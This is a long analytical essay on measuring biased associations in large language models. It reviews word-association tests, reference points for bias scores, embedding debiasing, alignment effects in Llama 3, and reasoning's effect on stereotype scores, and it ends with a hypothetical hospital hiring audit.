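The IAT puts people under time pressure, but the language model faces none. It writes its answer openly, and anyone who reads the prompt can guess what it is about. Bai and colleagues say that their test measures associations indirectly and doesn't show whether anything is conscious or unconscious, and they caution against comparing its scores directly with IAT scores. Their preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), called the two tests "LLM Implicit Bias" and "LLM Decision Bias". The published version gave the tests more neutral names and put "biased associations" in the title.

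Giving a test to people can show what it measures. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 Dutch speakers in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal, or "street language", is a variety of Dutch that developed in cities where migrants and their children live alongside other Dutch people. It includes words, such as *doekoe* for money, from Sranan, Papiamento, English and languages spoken in Morocco. Participants had to assign each of six Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one typical of people without.

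Each person did this four times, and the average score was .84. In 100 of the 160 tests, the person matched every Straattaal word with the name with a migration background and every standard word with the other name. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that people noticed the two kinds of word and applied a rule to the whole list. They conclude that when people take the test, it is mainly an indirect measure of explicit attitudes. The scores had no significant correlation with the same people's answers to direct questions, which fits this conclusion less well. But so many scores were at the maximum that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

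If the doctor took the test, her score would be an explicit report of an association, like the health workers' survey answers about gender and career.

It is unclear whether a model has the two kinds of process that psychologists distinguish in people. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that the same parameters produce a model's answers to direct and indirect questions, so a difference between the answers may come only from the wording of the prompt. It is therefore safest to call a model's association "implicit" only in the sense that an indirect question elicited it.

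### Sorting errors in place of reaction times

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, kept closer to the original IAT by giving the model a task with correct answers. On each trial, the model is given a word such as "salary" and chooses between two pairings. In the easy block, the pairings are "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and the correct choice for "salary" is "Male + Career". In the other block, they are "Female + Career" and "Male + Family", and the correct choice is "Female + Career". If a model makes more errors in this block, the stereotype may be interfering with the sorting. Cohen and Kincaid measure interference as the drop in the proportion of correct answers from the easy block to the other.

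Refusals could distort this measure. Suppose a model refuses to answer on eight of the 80 trials in the reversed block and sorts every other word correctly. A scorer who counts refusals as errors will find interference of .10. Cohen and Kincaid therefore estimate how likely the model is to give a valid answer separately from how likely a valid answer is to be correct. Every model gave valid answers on over 98% of trials for every topic. The table shows the interference among valid answers.

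| Model | Gender and career (95% interval) | Gender and science (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .086 (.026 to .173) | .020 (.003 to .057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .017 (.002 to .049) | .002 (−.002 to .011) |
| GPT-5 | .004 (−.003 to .017) | .001 (−.003 to .007) |

Each block had 80 trials, so Claude Sonnet 4's result for career amounts to about seven extra errors, and its result for science to fewer than two. GPT-5 made almost none. Each model did the task only once for each topic, and Cohen and Kincaid didn't vary the wording of the prompt, so another run might change the smaller figures.

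Cohen and Kincaid take the results to suggest that modern systems can largely avoid this interference. That is true of the sorting errors, but the errors may not reveal the associations. Even people with strong associations sort most words correctly in an IAT, which is why psychologists time them. GPT-5 may have weak associations between gender and career, or strong ones but follow the sorting rule anyway, as people can when nobody hurries them. Cohen and Kincaid also say that finding no interference doesn't prove neutrality.

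Other evidence makes strong associations more plausible. Oldenhof and colleagues gave a Dutch version of the LLM Word Association Test to GPT-5.1, the next version of GPT-5, and it scored .80 for the link between Straattaal and people with a migration background. The topics differ, and GPT-5 might have scored lower. Still, a developer who ran only the sorting test could conclude that a model lacks associations that appear when the task has no correct answer.

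### What models associate, claim and choose

People's associations, explicit reports and actions often disagree. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested each of 24 models for the same disagreement, using altruism as the topic. In the association task, each model sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under "self-interest" or "other-interest". For the explicit report, it rated itself on 15 statements about altruism. For behaviour, it advised a friend in 17 situations with only two options, such as keeping $100 or donating it all.

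The average association score was .87 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time (range 48% to 85%). Association scores correlated at .22 with choices, but the 95% interval runs from −.19 to .57, so there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one. An earlier pilot with eight models gave a correlation of −.63, which shows how unreliable such estimates are with few models.

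About ten of the models also scored above .9, which left little variation to predict anything with. The scores were probably this high because words like "selfless" and "charitable" refer to other people's interests by definition, so a high score mostly shows that a model has learned what they mean. Andric accepts that the scores represent explicit semantic associations rather than unconscious attitudes. Bai and colleagues found a clearer link between associations and decisions, but they used a single model, a single conversation and tasks with matching content.

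Andric's main claim is that models overrate themselves. Their average self-rating was 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which he converts to 77.5%, about 12 percentage points above their rate of altruistic choices. But a rating of 5.65 out of 7 isn't a prediction of choosing altruistically 77.5% of the time. The gap depends on how easily the scale produces high ratings and how much sacrifice the altruistic choices require. If the options had included donating $5 instead of $100, the models would probably have looked more altruistic, and the gap might have disappeared. A fairer test would be to ask each model to predict its choices in the same 17 situations.

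The rate of 65.6% is also hard to evaluate. Andric compares it with 50%, the rate for random choices, but random advice isn't a good standard, and a rate of 100% isn't obviously better. In one situation a stranger is drowning, and the altruistic option is to swim out instead of waiting for help. Many careful people would advise against it, since an untrained rescuer may drown too. To tell whether a model is too altruistic or not altruistic enough, researchers need to know what people judge to be right in each case.

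### Four reference points for one score

The same uncertainty affects every association score. Suppose the hospital tests three models before choosing one to rank applicants. In the test, each model matches words about nursing and words about being a doctor with either Julia or Ben. Model A scores .6, model B scores .3 and model C scores 0. People who take a comparable test score .3. After reading and reflection, they judge that a first name should make no difference to which job an applicant gets, so their endorsed value is 0.

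The makeup of the hospital's staff is another possible standard. In the earlier example, women held 90% of the nursing jobs and men held 50% of the doctor jobs. A model that assigned the names in those proportions would score .9 + .5 − 1 = .4. The table shows how far each model scores above or below each reference point.

| Model | Score | Zero association | Human associations (.3) | Endorsed judgments (0) | Hospital staff (.4) |
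|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .6 | +.6 | +.3 | +.6 | +.2 |
| B | .3 | +.3 | 0 | +.3 | −.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −.3 | 0 | −.4 |

Model B matches people's associations exactly but is still biased by the standard of their endorsed judgments. From its answers to one prompt, a researcher who wants to simulate how people react to names could accurately report that it reproduces human associations perfectly. From the same answers, an auditor checking the hospital's hiring could accurately report that it links women to nursing with a score of .3 and needs correcting.

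The hospital can reject model A without deciding which reference point to use, because model B is closer to all four. The choice between models B and C depends only on what the model is for. Model C is better for ranking applicants, where the target is people's endorsed judgments, while model B is better for simulating patients who mistake women doctors for nurses, where the target is people's associations.

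Most studies use zero. It requires no data from people, and the test defines it clearly as an even split. Zero is also the endorsed value in the hospital's case, which makes the two easy to confuse, but it isn't for Andric's words. Hardly anyone would judge on reflection that "selfless" belongs with self-interest as much as with other people's interests, so a score of 0 would indicate an error rather than impartiality. Bai and colleagues also doubt that zero is always best, because a model with no bias at all might be "race-blind" and unable to detect stereotypes when it needs to.

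In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2024) argued that some associations should follow the facts instead. More women than men do yoga, at least in Western countries, so a model that associates yoga more with women has learned something true. A model also needs to represent the fact that men have historically worked outside the home more than women, or it will write inaccurate history. Jessica's practical concern is that developers who want to remove unwanted associations would have to specify a huge number of concept pairs and change them without disturbing the pairs that should stay as they are.

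Real-world frequency also has problems as a reference point. Someone has to choose the population, since the share of nurses who are women differs between countries and decades. For many associations, such as those between race and the pleasant or unpleasant words in the race test, no real-world frequency exists. And a true frequency for a group may be the wrong basis for a decision about one person, as it was for appointing a nurse.

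The forced choice also makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose that men hold 60% of the jobs associated with each office word, and women do 60% of the tasks associated with each home word. A model that assigns names in these proportions scores .6 + .6 − 1 = .2, while one that always picks the more likely name scores 1. Both models have learned the facts correctly and differ only in how they answer. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a score of 1 that the model believes no men do housework.

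The endorsed judgment avoids these problems because, as with the figure for nurses, people can accept an association for one use and reject it for another. But Bai and colleagues didn't collect such judgments for their 21 stereotypes, so when they treat zero as unbiased, they are in effect guessing what people would say on reflection. The guess is probably right for hiring. It is less certain for the association between age and unpleasantness, or for healthy and unhealthy food, which they also tested. Many people would presumably stand by a preference for healthy food.

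Human performance is a useful reference point even for someone who rejects human associations as a target. Jessica suggests comparing a model with other ways of doing the same job. If managers choose the stereotyped candidate in 65% of cases and the model does so in 55%, replacing the managers with the model would reduce the bias but not eliminate it. If the model does so in 75% of cases, replacing them would increase the bias. This comparison works because both percentages come from the same decisions. Comparing associations is harder because an IAT score and a model's association score don't have a common unit.

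Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4 put all the unpleasant words with "black", and say that people also make this association, but less consistently and less extremely. They may well be right, but the evidence about people comes mostly from reaction times, and they say in their discussion that nobody knows how to compare these with the model's answers. Without data from people who did the same task, we can't tell whether a score of 1 exaggerates human associations or is an ordinary human result.

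### When people take the tests too

Oldenhof and colleagues collected the data needed for this comparison. In addition to the 40 people who took the word association test, 83 took an IAT on Straattaal and then rated Straattaal and standard Dutch directly, using sliders from 0 to 100. They rated each variety's association with having a migration background, as well as its age, gender, region, social class and how positive or negative it is.

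The average IAT score was .99, a strong association, and the average gap between the two ratings for migration background was 45 points. People therefore showed the association in their fast responses and also reported it openly. Across individuals, though, the two measures correlated at only .19, about the same as for many IATs.

Seven models answered the same rating questions and took the word association test in Dutch, with 75 Straattaal words and their equivalents. The table shows the results for people and models. The human figures come from the two separate groups.

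| | Word association score | Rating gap for migration background |
|---|---|---|
| People | .84 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .87 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | .80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .67 | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini | .55 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .48 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .41 | 41 |
| Qwen3 30B | .05 | −18 |

People scored .84 on the word association test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher. If a developer instead used the average IAT score, .99, as the human level, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would seem .12 too low, and all seven models would seem to have weaker associations than people. But the IAT uses a different scale, which runs from −2 to 2. The choice of human measure can therefore change whether the same model seems to understate or exaggerate an association.

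Giving people and models the same test puts their scores in the same units but doesn't remove every other difference. Lin argues that before comparing average scores from people and models, researchers must establish measurement invariance, meaning that a given strength of association leads to the same score in both. There are reasons to doubt that this holds here. The human average came largely from people who put every word on the stereotyped side, while the models varied more from word to word. Telling people which words were Straattaal and which names belonged to which group did not change their scores, but the same information raised the models' scores by .36 on average. Some of the prompts also had the models answer as Straattaal speakers, which lowered their averages.

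Trivial changes to a test can matter even more. Lin describes a study in which GPT-4 passed a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs 97.5% of the time, but 0% of the time when an object was on a box instead of in it. A match of .84 to .87 on one version of a test is therefore weak evidence of a match in general. Oldenhof and colleagues used six versions of their prompt, which reduced the risk that their results depended on a single version.

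They also found that association scores and ratings agreed more closely in models than in people. The correlation in models was .58 when the prompt didn't name the groups and either .67 or .73 when it did (the paper reports both figures). They suggest that people may have separate automatic and deliberate processes, which models lack. But the human correlation is across individual Dutch speakers, while the model correlation is across different products given different instructions. Products can differ in how much Straattaal they have learned, which would affect both scores and produce a correlation by itself. The IAT's low reliability for individuals also lowers the human correlation. A better comparison would use models that know Straattaal equally well, or include some people who had never heard it.

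Zero would be a strange reference point for this association, because Straattaal did develop partly among migrants and their children. A Dutch teacher could still accept the link after reflection, but might reject the idea that Straattaal is bad Dutch. When asked about positive and negative impressions, people rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch. The gap was only 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10 for GPT-5.1, partly because some prompts asked for a Straattaal speaker's view. Both models are too favourable to Straattaal if the target is people's explicit reports. They may be closer to what people would say on reflection, but we don't know, because participants weren't asked to reflect.

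Straattaal scores, like IAT scores, describe one contrast at a time. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) uses data that cover thousands of concepts. In the Small World of Words project, people saw a cue word and gave the first three words that came to mind, with 100 repetitions for each of about 12,000 cues. *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku, to the same cues in the same task. Using the same task and cues makes people and models much easier to compare than giving people an IAT and models a prompt.

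Abramski, Rossetti and Stella turned each set of answers into a network. Two words are connected if one was an answer to the other, and more frequent answers give the connection more weight. They then simulated what happens when someone hears a word. Suppose "woman" starts with 100 units of activation, and its connections to "man", "mother" and "doctor" have weights of 30, 15 and 5. At the first step, "woman" keeps 50 units and passes on the other 50 in proportion to the weights, so "doctor" receives 5. At each later step, every active word does the same. "Doctor" can therefore gain activation through "mother" or "hospital" even if few people answered "woman" with "doctor".

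If "doctor" ends up with more activation when the simulation starts from "man" than from "woman", the network has a gender association. The main gender test used five pairs of starting words, such as "female" and "male", and 50 adjectives, such as "compassionate" and "forceful". Other tests covered religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party. Earlier researchers found that activation levels correlate with how fast people recognise a word after seeing a related one, which gives some support for using these levels to measure human associations. The study found that the models' biases agreed with people's in some respects and differed in others.

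The method suits the association target well because it gives a value for every pair of words in a network, so a developer could compare people and a model on only the pairs where associations and considered judgments are likely to conflict. It doesn't ask for opinions, but it also lacks the time pressure of an IAT.

However, a hundred answers from one model may repeat each other more than answers from a hundred people, because people differ in their experience and the model produces all its answers from the same parameters. A word connects to 26 others on average in the human network, but to only 8 in Haiku's. Activation therefore has fewer routes to follow in Haiku's network, and it might fail to spread from "woman" to "forceful" because Haiku repeats the same few answers, rather than because it associates the two words less than people do. Researchers could check this by reducing the human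 data until its network is as sparse as Haiku's and seeing whether the differences remain.

The human network also can't provide the endorsed values, because someone who answers "nurse" to the cue "woman" has only said what came to mind.

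## Keeping associations while correcting judgments

The hospital in the earlier example needed one model to simulate its patients and another to rank job applicants. A single model might do both if it kept people's associations but based its decisions on the judgments they endorse. It would use the link between women and nursing to estimate how often patients mistake women doctors for nurses, but ignore it when ranking applicants for a nursing post.

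### The case for leaving associations in

The proposal goes back to Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who adapted the IAT to word embeddings. Their 2016 draft used "bias" for any prior information a system has, and "prejudice" for bias that does harm. They wrote that "eliminating bias is eliminating information", and argued that no algorithm can separate bias from prejudice because whether a link does harm depends on its use. For example, a link between women and nursing would do harm in hiring, but a historian would need it to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did a job.

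This is truer of some associations than of others. A model that lost the link between women and nursing would lose an employment statistic. Bryson (2017), a blog post by one of the draft's three authors, mentions that people link their right hand with good and their left with bad. That link matches no such fact, and almost nobody in Europe has believed for centuries that the left side of the body is bad. Removing it from a model would lose information about how people think, which matters for simulating them, but not information about hands.

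Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe AI as perception followed by action. Deleting an association changes the perception, and they would rather change the action, as people can. For example, someone may absorb from years of reading that women look after families, then learn in one conversation that gender needn't decide who does, and act on that. Their draft cites a laboratory study in which people's IAT scores didn't predict how cooperatively they behaved. The draft also suggests that machines may need something like the explicit memory people use to remember such rules.

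Bryson's example is the text prediction on a phone. It suggests the next word based on what people usually write, but it never suggests certain words, because a wrong guess would be offensive. The statistics still include those words, but a separate rule blocks them.

Rules are also easier to revise than vectors. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness, and ask who should determine whether to correct this. If people's views change, engineers could rewrite a rule without rebuilding everything the system has learned. In an earlier post, Bryson (2016) worried that technology companies would set new norms by quietly changing what words mean in their products. Someone still has to decide what the rules are, but outsiders can read a rule and object to it. Caliskan-Islam's co-author Arvind Narayanan similarly recommended, in Princeton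 Engineering's *Biased bots*, treating biases as part of the language and establishing an explicit way to determine which are acceptable.

Bryson wants the rules to follow what society currently accepts, which can differ from what people would accept on reflection. In Huckleberry Finn's Missouri, such rules would have required returning Jim to his owner. A developer who wants decisions to match endorsed judgments must first collect those judgments.

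### Taking gender out of word vectors

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were arguing against a method from the same summer. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had proposed removing gender from the vectors of words that aren't gendered by definition. They measured a word's gender bias by

$$\vec{w}\cdot(\overrightarrow{\text{he}}-\overrightarrow{\text{she}})$$

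which is zero when the word is equally close to "he" and "she", if all vectors have the same length. Their method sets the gender component to zero for words like "nurse" and leaves words like "mother" alone. It also makes each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs such as "brother" and "sister".

Three years later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information was still there. The method changes how close "nurse" is to "she", but hardly changes its distance from other neutral words. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for gender and one for everything else, with "nurse" at (−.4, .8), "receptionist" at (−.3, .7) and "captain" at (.4, −.6). Setting the first number to zero leaves "nurse" close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". Anyone who knows that "receptionist" leaned female before the change can guess that "nurse"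 did too.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding and had a program sort their debiased vectors into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier they trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. A different debiasing method, which trains a new embedding and concentrates gender in one removable number, did little better. Sorting recovered the original gender 85.6% of the time, and the classifier predicted it with 96.5% accuracy.

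Some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered isn't a stereotype. The words most associated with women included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and an embedding that captures their meanings will place them close together. The figures also come from the most gendered words in the vocabulary, so they would probably be lower for ordinary ones. But "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and male names were still closer than female names to career words. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program screening résumés could use such associations to favour men even if it ignored gender.

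This history supports half of the case against debiasing. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had predicted that prejudice would return through proxies, meaning words that stand in for gender, and Gonen and Goldberg found many. The draft also predicted that debiasing would necessarily harm meaning and accuracy, but both debiased embeddings did as well as before on tests of word similarity, perhaps because so much information had survived. The clearer danger was that a developer who checked only the distance to "he" and "she" would wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

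### A model that treats "black" and "white" as colours

Developers of language models mostly try to correct what a model writes. They start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further by rewarding helpful answers and discouraging offensive ones. The result is called an aligned model. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined how this training affected racial associations in Meta's Llama 3.

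The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds, matched in length and content. An implicit prompt might list "revolver" and "wallet" and tell the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The matching explicit prompt asks how much the model agrees that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for guilt and innocence. By the researchers' standard, an unbiased model should agree with almost none of the explicit statements and pair "black" with the negative word in about half of the implicit prompts.

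In the 70-billion-parameter version, alignment cut biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on implicit prompts, it raised the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word from 64.1% to 91.4%.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues looked inside the smaller version, which has 8 billion parameters. Each of a model's layers represents a word as a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt and pasted them over a placeholder in a question that asked whether the placeholder referred to race or color. Then they calculated

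$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P(\text{color})-\Delta P(\text{race})$$

where $\Delta P$ is the average change in the probability of each answer. A positive score means that the activations represent color more than race.

The aligned model scored .188, almost the same as the .189 it scored when the prompt told it to consider black and white purely as colours. It scored −.345 with names such as DeShawn and Jake, so it could represent race when the words were unambiguous. The base model scored −.022, close to an even balance. The paper's introduction reports that aligned models were 52.2% less likely to represent race in ambiguous contexts, but doesn't explain how this figure follows from the scores.

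Sun and colleagues suggest that training against racist answers takes effect only when the model represents race. If so, restoring that representation should reduce the bias. They tested this in two ways on the aligned 8-billion-parameter model. In the first, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", and the share of stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations in the early layers worked best, and replacing them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

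They also retrained parts of the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race. The table shows the results in percentages. BBQ is a benchmark of questions about people in everyday situations.

| Retrained layers | Stereotyped implicit pairings | Biased explicit answers | Biased BBQ answers | Responses without a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 61.1 | 46.5 | 0.7 |
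| Early (1–20) | 42.3 | 11.5 | 26.4 | 3.7 |
| Late (21–32) | 58.7 | 15.1 | 40.7 | 17.4 |

The retraining had the larger effect, but it is the weaker test of the explanation. In one example answer, White and Black employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". The model was therefore learning about discrimination as well as that "black" can refer to race, and either lesson could have changed its answers. Replacing the activations is a cleaner test, and it left the pairings well above 50%. The smaller model is also not well suited to testing the idea. Before retraining, it gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, so it had little of the restraint that a representation of race is supposed to trigger.

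It is also unclear what the implicit prompts measured. When told to treat the words as colours, the aligned 70-billion-parameter model still paired "black" with the negative word 93.6% of the time. It may have been repeating associations with the colour, since English has phrases like "black mood" and "black market", and many guns are black. With names in place of colour words, the figure was 38.5%, below an even split. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever produced it. That rule is reasonable for text that people will read, but it makes the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% weak evidence that alignment strengthened the model's association between Black people and guilt or weapons. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's perfect score on the earlier test with "white" and "black".

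The experiments do support the narrower claim that a rule against judging people by race can take effect only if the model represents a case as involving race. This matters for the two-layer proposal because a developer who removed that representation to make the model fairer could also disable the rule.

### Fifteen stereotypes with and without reasoning

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Reasoning looks like a natural place for the second layer, since it could correct a first answer that came from associations. Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning lowers scores on the LLM Word Association Test, where 0 means an even split and 1 a complete match with the stereotype. They tested 15 stereotypes, running each test 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without.

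| Model | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | .589 | .181 |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | .413 | .130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .519 | .491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .462 | .461 |

Claude's result is the most informative, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT they had to compare two models, which may differ in other ways. (Their GPT results for the separate stereotypes average .59 and .19 instead of .41 and .13, but the drop is large either way.) The Llama result provides almost no evidence about reasoning. That model has no reasoning setting, so they prompted it to think step by step, but in the same prompt they told it not to include any additional text.

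Gemini had reasoning switched on, but its mean score hardly changed, so reasoning alone is not enough to lower the scores. Apsel and Jones suggest that companies may have trained their models on social values in different ways.

The scores also changed by very different amounts across stereotypes, which the means don't show. With reasoning, Claude's score for men and careers fell from .995 to .028, and its score for race and guilt fell from .978 to .160. Its score for old age and unpleasant words barely changed (.904 to .887). Its score for "dark" and unpleasant words stayed at .998, which Apsel and Jones attribute to the many uses of "light" and "dark" that have nothing to do with skin. The words "black" and "white" were similarly ambiguous in Llama 3.

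Some scores were negative with reasoning, which reverses the stereotype. For body weight, Claude went from −.131 to −.719, meaning it mostly paired "fat" with pleasant words and "thin" with unpleasant ones. Negative scores cancel out positive ones in a mean, so the mean can understate the remaining bias. Claude's average distance from zero across the stereotypes fell from .61 to .32. By that measure, reasoning removed a little under half of the bias, compared with more than two-thirds when measured by the means.

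### Associations that reasoning left alone

Apsel and Jones then asked whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used words such as "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral but associate with bad and good things respectively. The models had to match each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words with either a word like "cause" or a word like "restore". Without reasoning, they tended to match the unpleasant words with words like "cause", as expected. With reasoning, the association scores didn't fall for any model, and they were slightly but not significantly higher for GPT and Claude.

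If reasoning switched a model from its associations to its explicit judgments, "cause" should have moved towards neutral. It didn't, so Apsel and Jones conclude that the effect may be specific to social bias. Their check that the models rate the two kinds of word as equally pleasant is fairly weak, because it compared only four words of each kind and the difference in Claude's ratings was close to significant (*p* = .069). But the contrast with the social stereotypes is large and would be hard to reconcile with a general switch.

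They offer two explanations for the effect on stereotypes. Reasoning might bring in values from the model's training at the start, or the model might first produce a stereotyped answer and then suppress it. In either case, the link between "cause" and nightmares would be unaffected, because no company trains a model to avoid it.

However, people who reflected on the two tasks might also treat them differently. They would have a reason to stop pairing Black people with guilt, since the pairing is unfair and could hurt someone, but no such reason to separate "cause" from "nightmares". When a test forces a choice, the words that "cause" usually appears with are as good a basis as any. The second experiment is therefore evidence against a general switch from association to reflection, but it doesn't show whether a model has learned to reflect on stereotypes or only to avoid them.

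The scores for individual stereotypes are more useful here, and they fit avoidance better. Someone who judged that weight has nothing to do with being pleasant would divide the words roughly evenly rather than give nearly all the pleasant ones to "fat". The largest drops were for the stereotypes linking race with guilt and gender with careers, which are among the best known. The age scores are harder to explain on either account, since GPT's rose from .467 to .752 with reasoning while Gemini's fell from .868 to .104.

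The target is the judgments that people endorse, so a developer can test whether a model's decisions keep matching them in cases its training didn't cover, without settling whether the model itself can endorse anything. Researchers could invent two peoples and give a model news stories in which one of them appears mostly in crime reports. They could then ask it which of two equally qualified applicants to hire, one from each people, and separately what readers of those stories would assume about the applicants. A model that has only learned a list of sensitive topics would probably use the crime reports in both answers. A model that used them only to predict the readers' assumptions would be much better evidence for the two-layer design.

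### Decisions without a reasoning step

With reasoning off, the same Claude model scored .589. In that sense it kept its associations, as the proposal intends, but it had no way to correct them. Reasoning takes time and money, so a company may leave it off for quick or routine tasks. A system that ranks documents by the distance between their vectors has no reasoning step.

Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, all equally good. A fast model picks 100 for closer reading, and a reasoning model chooses 10 of those. If the fast model's associations lead it to keep 12% of the men and 8% of the women, the reasoning model receives 60 men and 40 women. It can't reconsider the applicants it never receives, so even if it chooses fairly, it will pick six men and four women on average.

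The hospital could run the reasoning model on all 1,000 applications, or choose the first 100 with a simple rule that people have examined, such as whether the applicant has the required licence. Either would be safer than relying on a later step to undo an earlier one. Ambiguous cases are harder to fix this way, because the model may not represent the case as involving race or gender even when it has time to reason.

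### Testing whether an association affects a decision

The hospital has to test the model's decisions, because neither an association score nor the model's written reasoning can show that a decision was unaffected by an association. The model could give a convincing explanation based on experience and references even if the applicant's name affected how much weight it gave to each.

The simplest way is to change the name and nothing else. Suppose the hospital takes 2,000 old applications, makes one copy of each with a man's name and one with a woman's, and has the model accept or reject every copy. In 60 cases it accepts only the man's version, and in 40 only the woman's. The net advantage for men is

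$$\frac{60-40}{2000}=1\text{ percentage point}$$

with a standard error of about $\sqrt{60+40}/2000$, or half a point. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0 to 2 points. With 200 applications and the same rates, it would run from about −2 to 4 points, so a small test that finds no bias is little reassurance.

Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest that a model could infer an applicant's gender from details other than the name, such as a women's college or a career break. The hospital should vary these details too, after deciding which are relevant to the job. It should also run the test with reasoning on and off, and on both the fast and slow models.

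Researchers with access to a model's activations can also change the association itself, much as Sun and colleagues did with race. They could strengthen and then weaken the model's link between women and nursing, and see whether this changes its rankings. If it does, the association is affecting the decision, even if the name test showed no effect.

Any such test also needs a task where the association should affect the model's answer. The hospital could ask the same model how many patients will mistake a woman doctor for a nurse, and compare the answer with what happens on the wards. If the model now predicts that patients will never make this mistake, the developer has removed the association, and the hospital can't use the model to find out whether larger badges would help.
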